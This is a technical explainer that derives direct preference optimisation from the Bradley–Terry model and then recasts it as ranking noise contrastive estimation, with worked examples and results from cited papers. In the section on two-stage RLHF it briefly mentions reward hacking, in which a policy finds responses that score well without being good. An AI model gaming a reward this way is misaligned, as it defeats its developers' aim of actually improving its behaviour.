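# Direct preference optimisation read as noise contrastive estimation

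## Preference data, the Bradley–Terry model and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training item holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to the reinforcement learning that developers had used until then. The method spread quickly. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant, and new open models still go through a DPO stage in late 2026.

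Since 2024, several papers have shown that DPO's loss function has the form of noise contrastive estimation, an older statistical method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. The resemblance is easier to judge after reading the standard account of DPO, which begins with preference data.

### Preference pairs

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. It computes this probability one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model being trained is called the policy and written π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected response y_l (l for "losing").

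Besides comparing two responses, people can pick the best of a group, score responses, or rank several candidates (*The Alignment Ceiling*, 2023). Judging two responses is often easier than writing a good one.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected about 160,000 human comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two candidate responses and picked the more helpful and honest one; in a separate task, meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. The interface recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest ones. They treated every remaining comparison as a binary label of equal weight, with no ties. The labels are noisy. Anthropic's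 researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the workers, who were not expected to check facts closely, often preferred responses with broken web links.

Language models now do most of this labelling. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a typical method. The developers generated responses with 24 models ranging from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters then scored each response from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The developers averaged the four scores and paired the best response to each prompt with the worst, giving 245,898 pairs.

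*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model, were built without anyone judging the responses. For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, so the label records only which model wrote which. This approach, called delta learning, rests on the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. Further imitation of Qwen3 32B's responses had made the Olmo model worse, but the same responses were useful when paired with bad ones. For the non-reasoning version of the model, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

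Others, including the developers of Instella-MoE, have since reused the Olmo reasoning data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pairing of a strong and a weak Qwen3 model. The recipe may not work as well in every setting. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, by 0.17 percentage points over seven benchmarks, while a dataset drawn from a mixed pool of models raised it by 3.18 points.

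### The two-stage method

Before DPO, developers used preference pairs to improve a model in two stages, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They started from a model already trained to imitate good example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference model, π_ref.

They first fitted a reward model r(x, y), usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for each response. The pairs contain choices and no numbers, so the fit needs an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

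P(y_w beats y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An advantage of one unit raises that chance to 73%, and an advantage of three units raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, and Bai and colleagues convert between the two scales at about 174 Elo points per unit of reward. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

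Fitting the reward model is an ordinary binary classification problem in which we maximise the probability of the observed choices, or equivalently minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs.

The second stage trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over responses y that the policy itself generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses; it equals zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The setting β fixes the price of leaving the reference model. Without such a price the policy could wander into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

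This second stage requires the most computation. Developers can't calculate gradients in the usual way through the choice of discrete tokens, so they turned to reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy has to generate new responses throughout training, and PPO needs a critic network in addition to the policy, the reference model and the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also lists instability and reward hacking as problems. In reward hacking, the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

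### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

The second stage has an exact solution in theory. Rafailov and colleagues used it to rewrite the first stage so that it trains the policy directly. Their argument has four steps.

Take one prompt x, any reward function r and any candidate policy π. Dividing the objective by β and gathering everything under one average gives

E[r(x, y)/β − log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

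Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model with the exponential of the reward:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Written in terms of π⋆, the objective is log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the optimum. Some recent papers, including *FestDPO* (2026), call it the reward-tilted distribution. A smaller β gives a stronger tilt. One extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a response relative to another by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

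The formula has little direct use because the partition function Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses that are exactly 100 tokens long.

The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

which expresses the reward through the policy that would be optimal for it. The intractable Z(x) is still there, but it now stands in a term of its own, and that term depends only on the prompt.

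Third, subtract. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels from their difference. Since the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but the difference, the probability of a preference becomes

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log(π⋆(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π⋆(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

with no reward model and no partition function left in it.

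The last step puts the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown π⋆ and fits it by maximum likelihood, just as developers used to fit the reward model. The loss is the average over the pairs of

−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The quantity β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward, written r̂(x, y). In this notation the DPO loss is −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), which is the reward-model loss with r̂ in place of r. Two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every family of rewards that differ in this way has a member of the form β log(π / π_ref), so the change of variables loses no generality.

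*FestDPO* states that minimising this loss trains the policy to match the reward-tilted distribution. This holds in the ideal case, where preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough pairs to determine the rewards, but it is not guaranteed for a finite set of noisy pairs.

### A worked value and the gradient

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the two models assign one pair the following log-probabilities, invented for the purpose.

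| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −42 | −60 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −45 | −55 |
| Log of the density ratio (policy over reference) | +3 | −5 |
| Implicit reward (β times the line above) | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the policy in effect assigns the recorded preference a probability of 69%, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller had preferred the other response, the difference would be −0.8 and the loss about 1.17. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

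A value of β means little without the exact form of the loss. The developers of Apertus 1.5 used 0.1 in one DPO stage and 25 in another, but in the latter they divided the log-probabilities by the length of the response, so the two settings are equivalent for a response of 250 tokens. Lambert writes that β explicitly sets the KL distance between the trained policy and the reference model. This is a little too strong, because β sets the trade-off between reward and distance, and how far the policy moves also depends on the preference pairs and the length of training.

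The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, shows what the loss does with each pair. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference model, being frozen, contributes nothing further. The gradient of the loss is therefore the average over the pairs of

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

Training steps against this gradient. The bracket gives the direction of the step, towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong order. In the worked example it is 0.31. It would be 0.69 if the labels were swapped, and it shrinks towards zero for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The β in front scales the whole update. Rafailov and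 colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without the σ weight.

### Results, and a second starting point

The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone using GPT-2-large, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In another, GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters who compared the two methods preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

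Later work suggests that DPO's results depend heavily on where the pairs come from. Starting from the same fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, the Apertus developers ran DPO once on their fixed dataset and once "online", with the current policy writing both responses and a judge model labelling them during training. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions, the score barely changed with the fixed dataset (80.2 before, 80.0 after) but rose to 86.1 with the online version. The two runs also used different judges and some different settings, but the loss had the same basic form in both.

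The derivation from reinforcement learning offers little insight into such a difference. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference model, and when that model is unavailable they build a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. But none of the four steps depends on where the responses came from, because the Bradley–Terry formula applies to any two responses to a prompt. A second derivation starts from the task of telling data from noise, in which a classifier has to guess the source of each item. The question is whether this derivation leads to the same loss, and what it then implies about the distribution that the policy learns.

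## How noise contrastive estimation learns a distribution

The partition function that cancelled in the derivation of DPO is an old obstacle in statistics. It appears whenever a model gives every item y a score s_θ(y) and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_θ(y) = exp(s_θ(y)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ_y exp(s_θ(y))

Researchers call such a model unnormalised, or energy-based. These models are flexible because any function can serve as the score, but Z(θ) is a sum over every possible item and changes whenever θ changes.

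The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which here means maximising the average of s_θ(y) − log Z(θ) over the observed data. Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the gradient of log Z(θ) is an average over items drawn from the model itself, so every training step needs fresh samples from a distribution that is hard to sample. Replacing log Z(θ) with a free number c, fitted along with θ, fails under maximum likelihood because s_θ(y) − c grows without limit as c falls.

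Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed an objective in which c can safely be a free parameter in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010), and worked out the theory in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012). Their method compares the data with artificial noise, whose distribution q we know because we chose it. A classifier can estimate how many times more common each item is in the data than in the noise, and multiplying this ratio by q gives the data distribution.

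### Telling data from noise

Suppose the data come from an unknown distribution p_data, and for every data item we draw K noise items from q. We mix the two and pick an item y. Before we look at it, the odds that it is data are 1 to K. After we look, Bayes' rule gives

P(data | y) = p_data(y) / [p_data(y) + K q(y)]

and the log-odds are

log [P(data | y) / P(noise | y)] = log(p_data(y) / q(y)) − log K

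With one noise item per data item, log K is zero and the log-odds equal the log of the density ratio.

We can't evaluate this formula, since p_data is unknown, but we can train a classifier to approximate it. Let h(y) be the probability that the classifier assigns to "data". The standard loss for such a task is

−E_data[log h(y)] − K · E_noise[log(1 − h(y))]

A single item y contributes −p_data(y) log h(y) − K q(y) log(1 − h(y)) to this loss. Setting the derivative with respect to h(y) to zero gives h(y) / (1 − h(y)) = p_data(y) / (K q(y)), and this is the only minimum because the contribution is convex in h(y). So the best classifier outputs the probability, given by Bayes' rule, that y came from the data, and its log-odds equal log(p_data(y) / q(y)) − log K.

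To fit an unnormalised model, we build the model into the classifier:

h(y) = σ(s_θ(y) − c − log q(y) − log K)

The expression inside σ would equal the log-odds if the data came from the model and c were the log of its partition function. Binary NCE fits θ and c together by ordinary logistic regression.

A case with three possible items shows the whole procedure. The noise is uniform and K is 1.

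| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Noise probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Optimal classifier output | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Odds of data against noise | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Odds times noise probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last line is the data distribution, recovered using only the classifier and the noise distribution. A model with scores log 6, log 3 and log 1 would match it with c = log 10, the log of the model's partition function.

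The recovered values sum to one, although the training did not require it. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that this happens in general if the data is unlimited and the classifier is flexible enough, because the loss then has a single optimum, the normalised data distribution. The noise items fix the scale. If the model doubled all its values, to 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the classifier would give data items a higher probability of being data, and their part of the loss would fall from 0.64 to 0.38. But it would also give noise items a higher probability of being data, so the noise part would rise from 0.64 to 1.01, and the total from 1.28 to 1.39. Maximum likelihood with a free c has no noise term to offset the gain from scaling up the values.

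Binary NCE also gives a good estimate of the partition function Z. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (Martino, 2026) reviews results showing that, for fixed θ, this estimate is the same as that of optimal bridge sampling, an established way to compute normalising constants from samples of two distributions.

### Picking the data item out of a set

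A language model is conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of y in a context x, such as a prompt or the preceding words. An unnormalised conditional model has a separate partition function Z(x) for every context, so binary NCE needs a constant c(x) for each one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and contexts of three words, it would need a trillion constants.

Ranking NCE avoids the constants by changing the classification task. For a given context x, we draw one item from the data and K items from the noise, shuffle them, and ask which of the K + 1 items is the data item. If it is item i, the probability of seeing this particular set is p_data(y_i | x) times the product of q(y_j) over all the other items. Every position is equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule divides this quantity by the sum of the same quantity over all positions. Dividing top and bottom by the product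 of all the q's leaves

P(item i is the data | x, y_0, …, y_K) = [p_data(y_i | x) / q(y_i)] / Σ_k [p_data(y_k | x) / q(y_k)]

which is the density ratio of item i as a share of the total. Now put the model exp(s_θ(x, y)) / Z(x) in the place of p_data. Every term, above and below the line, contains the same factor 1 / Z(x), and it cancels. So does any other factor that depends on the context alone: adding an arbitrary amount c(x) to all the scores for a context changes no prediction. The noise distribution may depend on x as well without affecting the argument. If y_0 is the data item, the loss is

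−log { exp(s_θ(x, y_0) − log q(y_0)) / Σ_k exp(s_θ(x, y_k) − log q(y_k)) }

In the three-item example, if A appears with one noise item, B, the probability that A is the data item is 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.9), or 67%. For A with C, it is 86%. Multiplying all three density ratios by ten would not change either probability. Ranking NCE therefore learns the proportion 6 to 3 to 1 for A, B and C but not their total, so getting actual probabilities still requires computing or estimating the partition function. With a single noise item, the formula reduces to σ applied to the difference between two log density ratios, which is the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.

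The best-known version of the ranking loss is InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced it for learning useful features from speech, images and text. In the paper's speech experiments, the context was a stretch of a recording, the data item was what came shortly afterwards, and the noise items were pieces from elsewhere in the dataset. InfoNCE uses the network's output as the whole exponent, without subtracting log q. At the optimum, the exponential of that output is proportional to the density ratio p_data(y | x) / q(y), whatever the number of noise items, and training does not require computing q. The network's output is therefore a log density ratio up to a constant, whereas the score in ranking NCE is a log-probability up to a constant. DPO's implicit reward is also a log density ratio, multiplied by β.

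The same loss trains CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) explain that CLIP's similarity score for an image and a caption is the log of a density ratio, plus a term that depends only on the image. The ratio is the caption's probability given the image divided by its overall probability. They used the scores to weight training images by CLIP's estimate of how well each fitted a one-line description, such as "A photo of pets". Training models from scratch with these weights improved their performance on classifying such images by up to 7 percentage points.

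### When each form finds the right distribution

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the truth as the number of training examples grows. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, worked out when each form of NCE is consistent. The ranking form is consistent for any number of noise items, even one, if some setting of the parameters gives the correct conditional distribution after normalisation. The binary form with a single constant c also requires that the model be able to represent the distribution with the same partition function in every context.

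Their proof for the ranking form follows from the posterior above. With unlimited data, the loss is an average cross-entropy between the true probabilities of each item being the one drawn from the data and the model's probabilities. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two match, so at the optimum they match for every context and set of items. If two models give the same probabilities in all these cases, their scores can differ only by an amount c(x) that depends on the context, and normalisation removes that difference.

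Binary NCE with a single normalising constant can fail to recover the true distribution even when the model can represent it exactly. Suppose there are two equally frequent contexts and two possible items, and the noise is uniform. In context 1 the items have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4; in context 2 both have 1/2. The model has one parameter for the first item in context 1 and a second parameter shared by the other three cases. Unnormalised weights of 1 and 3 fit the true distribution exactly, but the partition function is then 1 + 3 = 4 in context 1 and 3 + 3 = 6 in context 2, and one constant can't match both. Binary NCE instead fits the shared parameter to the average of its three probabilities (3/4, 1/2 and 1/2), which is 7/12. After normalisation, the first item in context 1 gets a probability of 30% instead of 25%, and more data doesn't correct this error.

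Ma and Collins saw the same effect in simulations with 100 possible items and 16,000 examples. Binary NCE without context-specific constants ended at a KL divergence of 0.19 from the true distribution with 100 contexts and 0.26 with 400. Adding a constant for each context restored consistency but meant estimating more parameters, and the error still grew with the number of contexts, unlike the error of the ranking form.

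Their results on real text are less clear-cut. They trained small recurrent language models, with two layers of 200 to 1,500 units each, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. The table gives each model's perplexity on test data, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, so lower is better. Both forms of NCE used 1,600 noise words per example.

| Training method | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
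|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking NCE | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary NCE | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Ranking NCE with penalty | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Binary NCE with penalty | 104.8 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Without the penalty, the binary form did better at every size, despite its weaker guarantee. Ma and Collins suggest that these networks are flexible enough to keep their partition functions nearly constant on their own. This would also explain an earlier finding they recount, that Mnih and Teh's 2012 language model worked with all its context-specific constants set to zero. The penalty in the last two rows pushes log Z(x) towards zero in every context. It improved the ranking form a good deal, enough to overtake the binary form at the two larger sizes. Keeping the partition function constant seems to help in practice even where consistency doesn't require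 it.

### What the guarantees assume

The consistency results require a model that can represent the data distribution, some technical conditions that maximum likelihood also requires, and three assumptions about the noise and the sampling.

The noise distribution q must be known. The classifier learns the ratio of the data density to the density of the noise it was trained on, and we multiply that ratio by q to recover the data distribution. If the q we use is wrong by some factor for an item, our estimate for that item is wrong by the same factor. Suppose that the noise in the three-item example really had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we assumed that it was uniform. We would recover 0.40, 0.33 and 0.17, which do not sum to one. InfoNCE avoids computing q only because it stops at the density ratio. That ratio is still relative to the noise that supplied the samples, and turning it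 into a distribution over items requires q.

The noise must also cover the data, so q(y) must be above zero wherever p_data(y) is. If the noise never produced item C, every C in the mixture would come from the data. The classifier would push the odds for C towards infinity, and we could not recover from them that C makes up a tenth of the data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the extreme case where all the data are positive numbers and all the noise is negative, which makes estimation impossible.

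Finally, the draws must be independent, because the ranking derivation multiplies the probability of the data item by the probabilities of the noise items. If someone chooses each noise item by comparing it with the data item, this product is no longer the probability of the set, and the density ratios no longer give the correct posterior.

### Too few noise items, or noise too far away

Consistency concerns the limit of unlimited data. With a finite dataset, both the amount and the kind of noise affect the accuracy.

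Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculate that, when the model is already normalised and the noise has the same distribution as the data, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 1/K times the best achievable value, where K is the number of noise items per data item. The variance is therefore twice the optimum when K is 1 and 1.1 times the optimum when K is 10. As K grows without limit, the estimate becomes as accurate as maximum likelihood, whatever the noise distribution. For conditional models, Ma and Collins bound the gap to maximum likelihood by a constant divided by K for the binary form and by a constant divided by √K for the ranking form, each under its own assumptions. Halving the ranking bound therefore takes four times as many noise items. In their simulations, though, a very small K was enough when the dataset was large.

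The gradient of the ranking loss helps explain why more noise helps. Dai and Du show that it equals the maximum likelihood gradient, with a weighted average over the K + 1 items in the set replacing the average over the whole model distribution. With one noise item (K = 1), the average covers only two items, so the approximation is crude, but the method is still consistent because the ranking loss has its own optimum at the true distribution. As Ma and Collins point out, this is a stronger guarantee than approximating the likelihood gradient directly with samples, where the bias disappears only as K grows. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this view of the gradient to the choice of rejected responses.

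More noise items help little when the noise looks nothing like the data. A classifier can then separate the two almost perfectly using some crude feature, so training does little to make it learn anything finer. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the density-chasm problem. In their example, the data come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millionth, and the noise comes from a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier has the correct form and a single parameter, and a grid search finds the best fit. Even so, with 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was far from the truth. This is unsurprising because fewer than one noise item in a million falls within one of the data's standard deviations from the centre, so the sample almost certainly contains no noise where the data are.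 Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

In their experiments, the trouble began when the KL divergence between data and noise exceeded about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Long sequences can easily reach this level because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.1 nats per token amounts to 20 nats over 200 tokens.

In *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) proved that the usual training algorithms also fail when the noise is far from the data, even with unlimited data. They drew data and noise from two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres a distance R apart, and started the model at the noise distribution. The loss begins at log 2, about 0.69, and its minimum is roughly exp(−R²/8), or about four millionths for R = 10.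 The loss is so flat around the minimum that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the distance. They propose rescaling each gradient to a fixed length and replacing the logarithmic loss with an exponential one. For a broad class of distributions, including the bell curve, this combination provably reduces the number of steps from exponential to polynomial.

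Van den Oord and colleagues observed a milder form of the problem in speech. They tested their features by how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from them. Accuracy was 65.5% when the noise pieces came from the same speaker as the data, but fell to 57.3% when they came from a mixture of speakers and excluded the current recording. This is probably because the network could then usually tell the data from the noise by voice alone, so it had less need to represent the sounds.

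Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend choosing noise that resembles the data. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) showed that other noise distributions can give estimates with lower variance than the data's own distribution, which many researchers had assumed was ideal. The best noise distribution may not even belong to the same family as the data.

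When no suitable noise is available, Rhodes and colleagues construct a series of intermediate datasets that lead gradually from the data to the noise. They train a classifier between each neighbouring pair and multiply the resulting density ratios together. The intermediate distributions cancel, leaving the ratio of data to noise. Each classifier's task is hard enough for it to learn from, and in the bell-curve example the same 10,000 samples now gave an almost exact answer. For discrete data, they make each intermediate item by taking some components from a noise item and the rest from a data item.

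## From ranking against noise to the DPO loss

The ranking NCE loss with a single noise item and the DPO loss both apply σ to the difference between two log density ratios. The two losses are the same when the reward-tilted distribution is the data distribution and the reference model is the noise distribution.

### Guessing which response is the tilted one

Take a prompt x and a reward r, and reweight the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

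t(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

This is the reward-tilted distribution from the derivation of DPO, with β set to 1. We independently draw one response from t and one from π_ref, then shuffle them. The task is to identify which response in the pair y₁, y₂ came from t.

This is ranking NCE with t as the data, π_ref as the noise and K = 1, so the posterior is the density ratio of y₁ as a share of the total:

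P(y₁ came from t | x, y₁, y₂) = [t(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] / [t(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) + t(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

By the definition of t, each density ratio t(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) equals exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x). The partition function cancels, which leaves

P(y₁ came from t | x, y₁, y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

which is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. In the standard account of DPO, this formula is an assumption about how people choose. Here it follows from the way we made the pair, and nobody has expressed a preference.

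To learn the reward, we put the implicit reward r̂ in its place and minimise the negative log-probability of the right answer. If y_w is the response from t and y_l the one from π_ref, the loss is

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

and this is the DPO loss.

In the ranking NCE derivation of DPO, the reference model corrects for the noise, whereas in the first derivation it entered through the KL penalty. When β is 1, the model that we fit is the policy itself, so its score is log π_θ(y | x). Ranking NCE subtracts the log of the noise density, π_ref(y | x), which gives log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). With any other β, the distribution that the classifier fits to t is proportional to π_ref · (π_θ / π_ref)^β, and the policy itself is tilted by r/β.

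The argument works for any two sources of text. *Learning from Verbal Feedback without Overgeneralization*, or *RLVF* (2024), contains a version in which one policy, π₊, writes every preferred response and another, π₋, writes every dispreferred one. These pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a reward of log(π₊(y | x) / π₋(y | x)) plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. In the paper's simulation, with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs, a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss matched this formula. So even the pairs for Olmo 3 Think, which nobody judged, have a well-defined Bradley–Terry reward.

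### Three responses, and how often each pair appears

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and the exponentiated rewards exp(r) are 1, 2 and 4. Then Z is 7/3, and the tilted distribution t assigns them probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, B beats A in 2/3 of comparisons, C beats A in 4/5, and C beats B in 2/3.

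Two procedures produce labelled pairs with these win rates. In exact ranking NCE, we draw the winner from t and the loser from the reference model. In annotation, we draw both responses from the reference model, and a labeller picks the winner with the Bradley–Terry probability. The two procedures differ in how often they produce each pair.

| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins for the better response | 2/3 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
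| Chance of the pair in exact ranking NCE | 3/21 | 5/21 | 6/21 |
| Chance of the pair in annotation | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

Under either procedure, the two responses are identical in the remaining third of draws, so the loss is log 2 for any model. The informative pairs are weighted 3 : 5 : 6 in exact ranking NCE and equally in annotation.

Ranking NCE produces an unordered pair with probability π_ref(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x) [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] / Z(x). In annotation, the probability is 2 π_ref(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x). Pairs with high rewards are therefore more common in ranking NCE than in annotation, because one member comes from a distribution that favours high rewards. The same holds for candidate sets of any size, and the average cross-entropy that Ma and Collins derive weights each set by the probability of drawing it.

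For a model of unlimited capacity, the weights do not change the optimum. Each pair's cross-entropy is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by log 2 for A and B, log 2 for B and C, and log 4 for A and C. These three requirements are compatible, so one set of implicit rewards minimises all the cross-entropies at once.

Now suppose the model can't distinguish B from C and has to give them the same implicit reward, higher than A's by u. The pair of B and C then contributes a constant to the loss, so the other two pairs determine u. The best value of σ(u) is the weighted average of 2/3 and 4/5. With weights of 3 and 5, it is 3/4, so exp(u) is 3. With equal weights, it is 11/15, so exp(u) is 2.75. If β is 1, the policy gives A a probability of 1/7 in the first case and 2/13 in the second. Only the first case, which is exact ranking NCE, recovers the true probability of A under t.

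The error here is small, but it can be much larger. Language models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so they can't express every reward function. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that, given unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the policy can express. They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates of each pair, weighted by how often that pair is compared in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights don't affect the result.

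Their counterexample has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform starting policy, and a single parameter that can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If comparisons of the first and third responses dominate the data, DPO raises the probability of the first above that of the third. This makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained policy. A short calculation shows that this happens once the first and third responses are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. In exact ranking NCE, that pair would have the smallest weight of the three pairs, since its exponentiated rewards have the smallest sum.

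### K responses with rewards: InfoNCA

Many datasets contain several rated responses for each prompt. Rating K responses takes K judgements, while comparing them all in pairs takes K(K − 1)/2. DPO needs pairs, so developers have to discard the ratings and often some of the responses. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) derived a loss, InfoNCA (the A stands for alignment), that uses the ratings and all the responses.

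The guessing task extends to K responses. One response comes from the reference model tilted by exp(r/α), and the other K − 1 come from the reference model itself. The reward temperature α controls the strength of the tilt. By the same argument, the probability that response i is the tilted one is exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α), where r_i is its reward.

Sampling from the tilted distribution is impractical, but we can draw all K responses from the reference model and correct for this by giving each one a weight equal to its density ratio, exp(r_i/α) / Z(x). The exact loss is then the average, over such sets, of

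−Σ_i [exp(r_i/α) / Z(x)] · log { exp(r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(r̂_j) }

The partition function Z(x) is still unknown, so Huayu Chen and colleagues estimate it by the mean of exp(r_j/α) over the K responses in the set. Apart from a constant factor, this gives the InfoNCA loss:

−Σ_i [exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)] · log { exp(r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(r̂_j) }

The first factor is a soft label that gives each response a share of the credit, and the logarithm contains the policy's prediction of that share.

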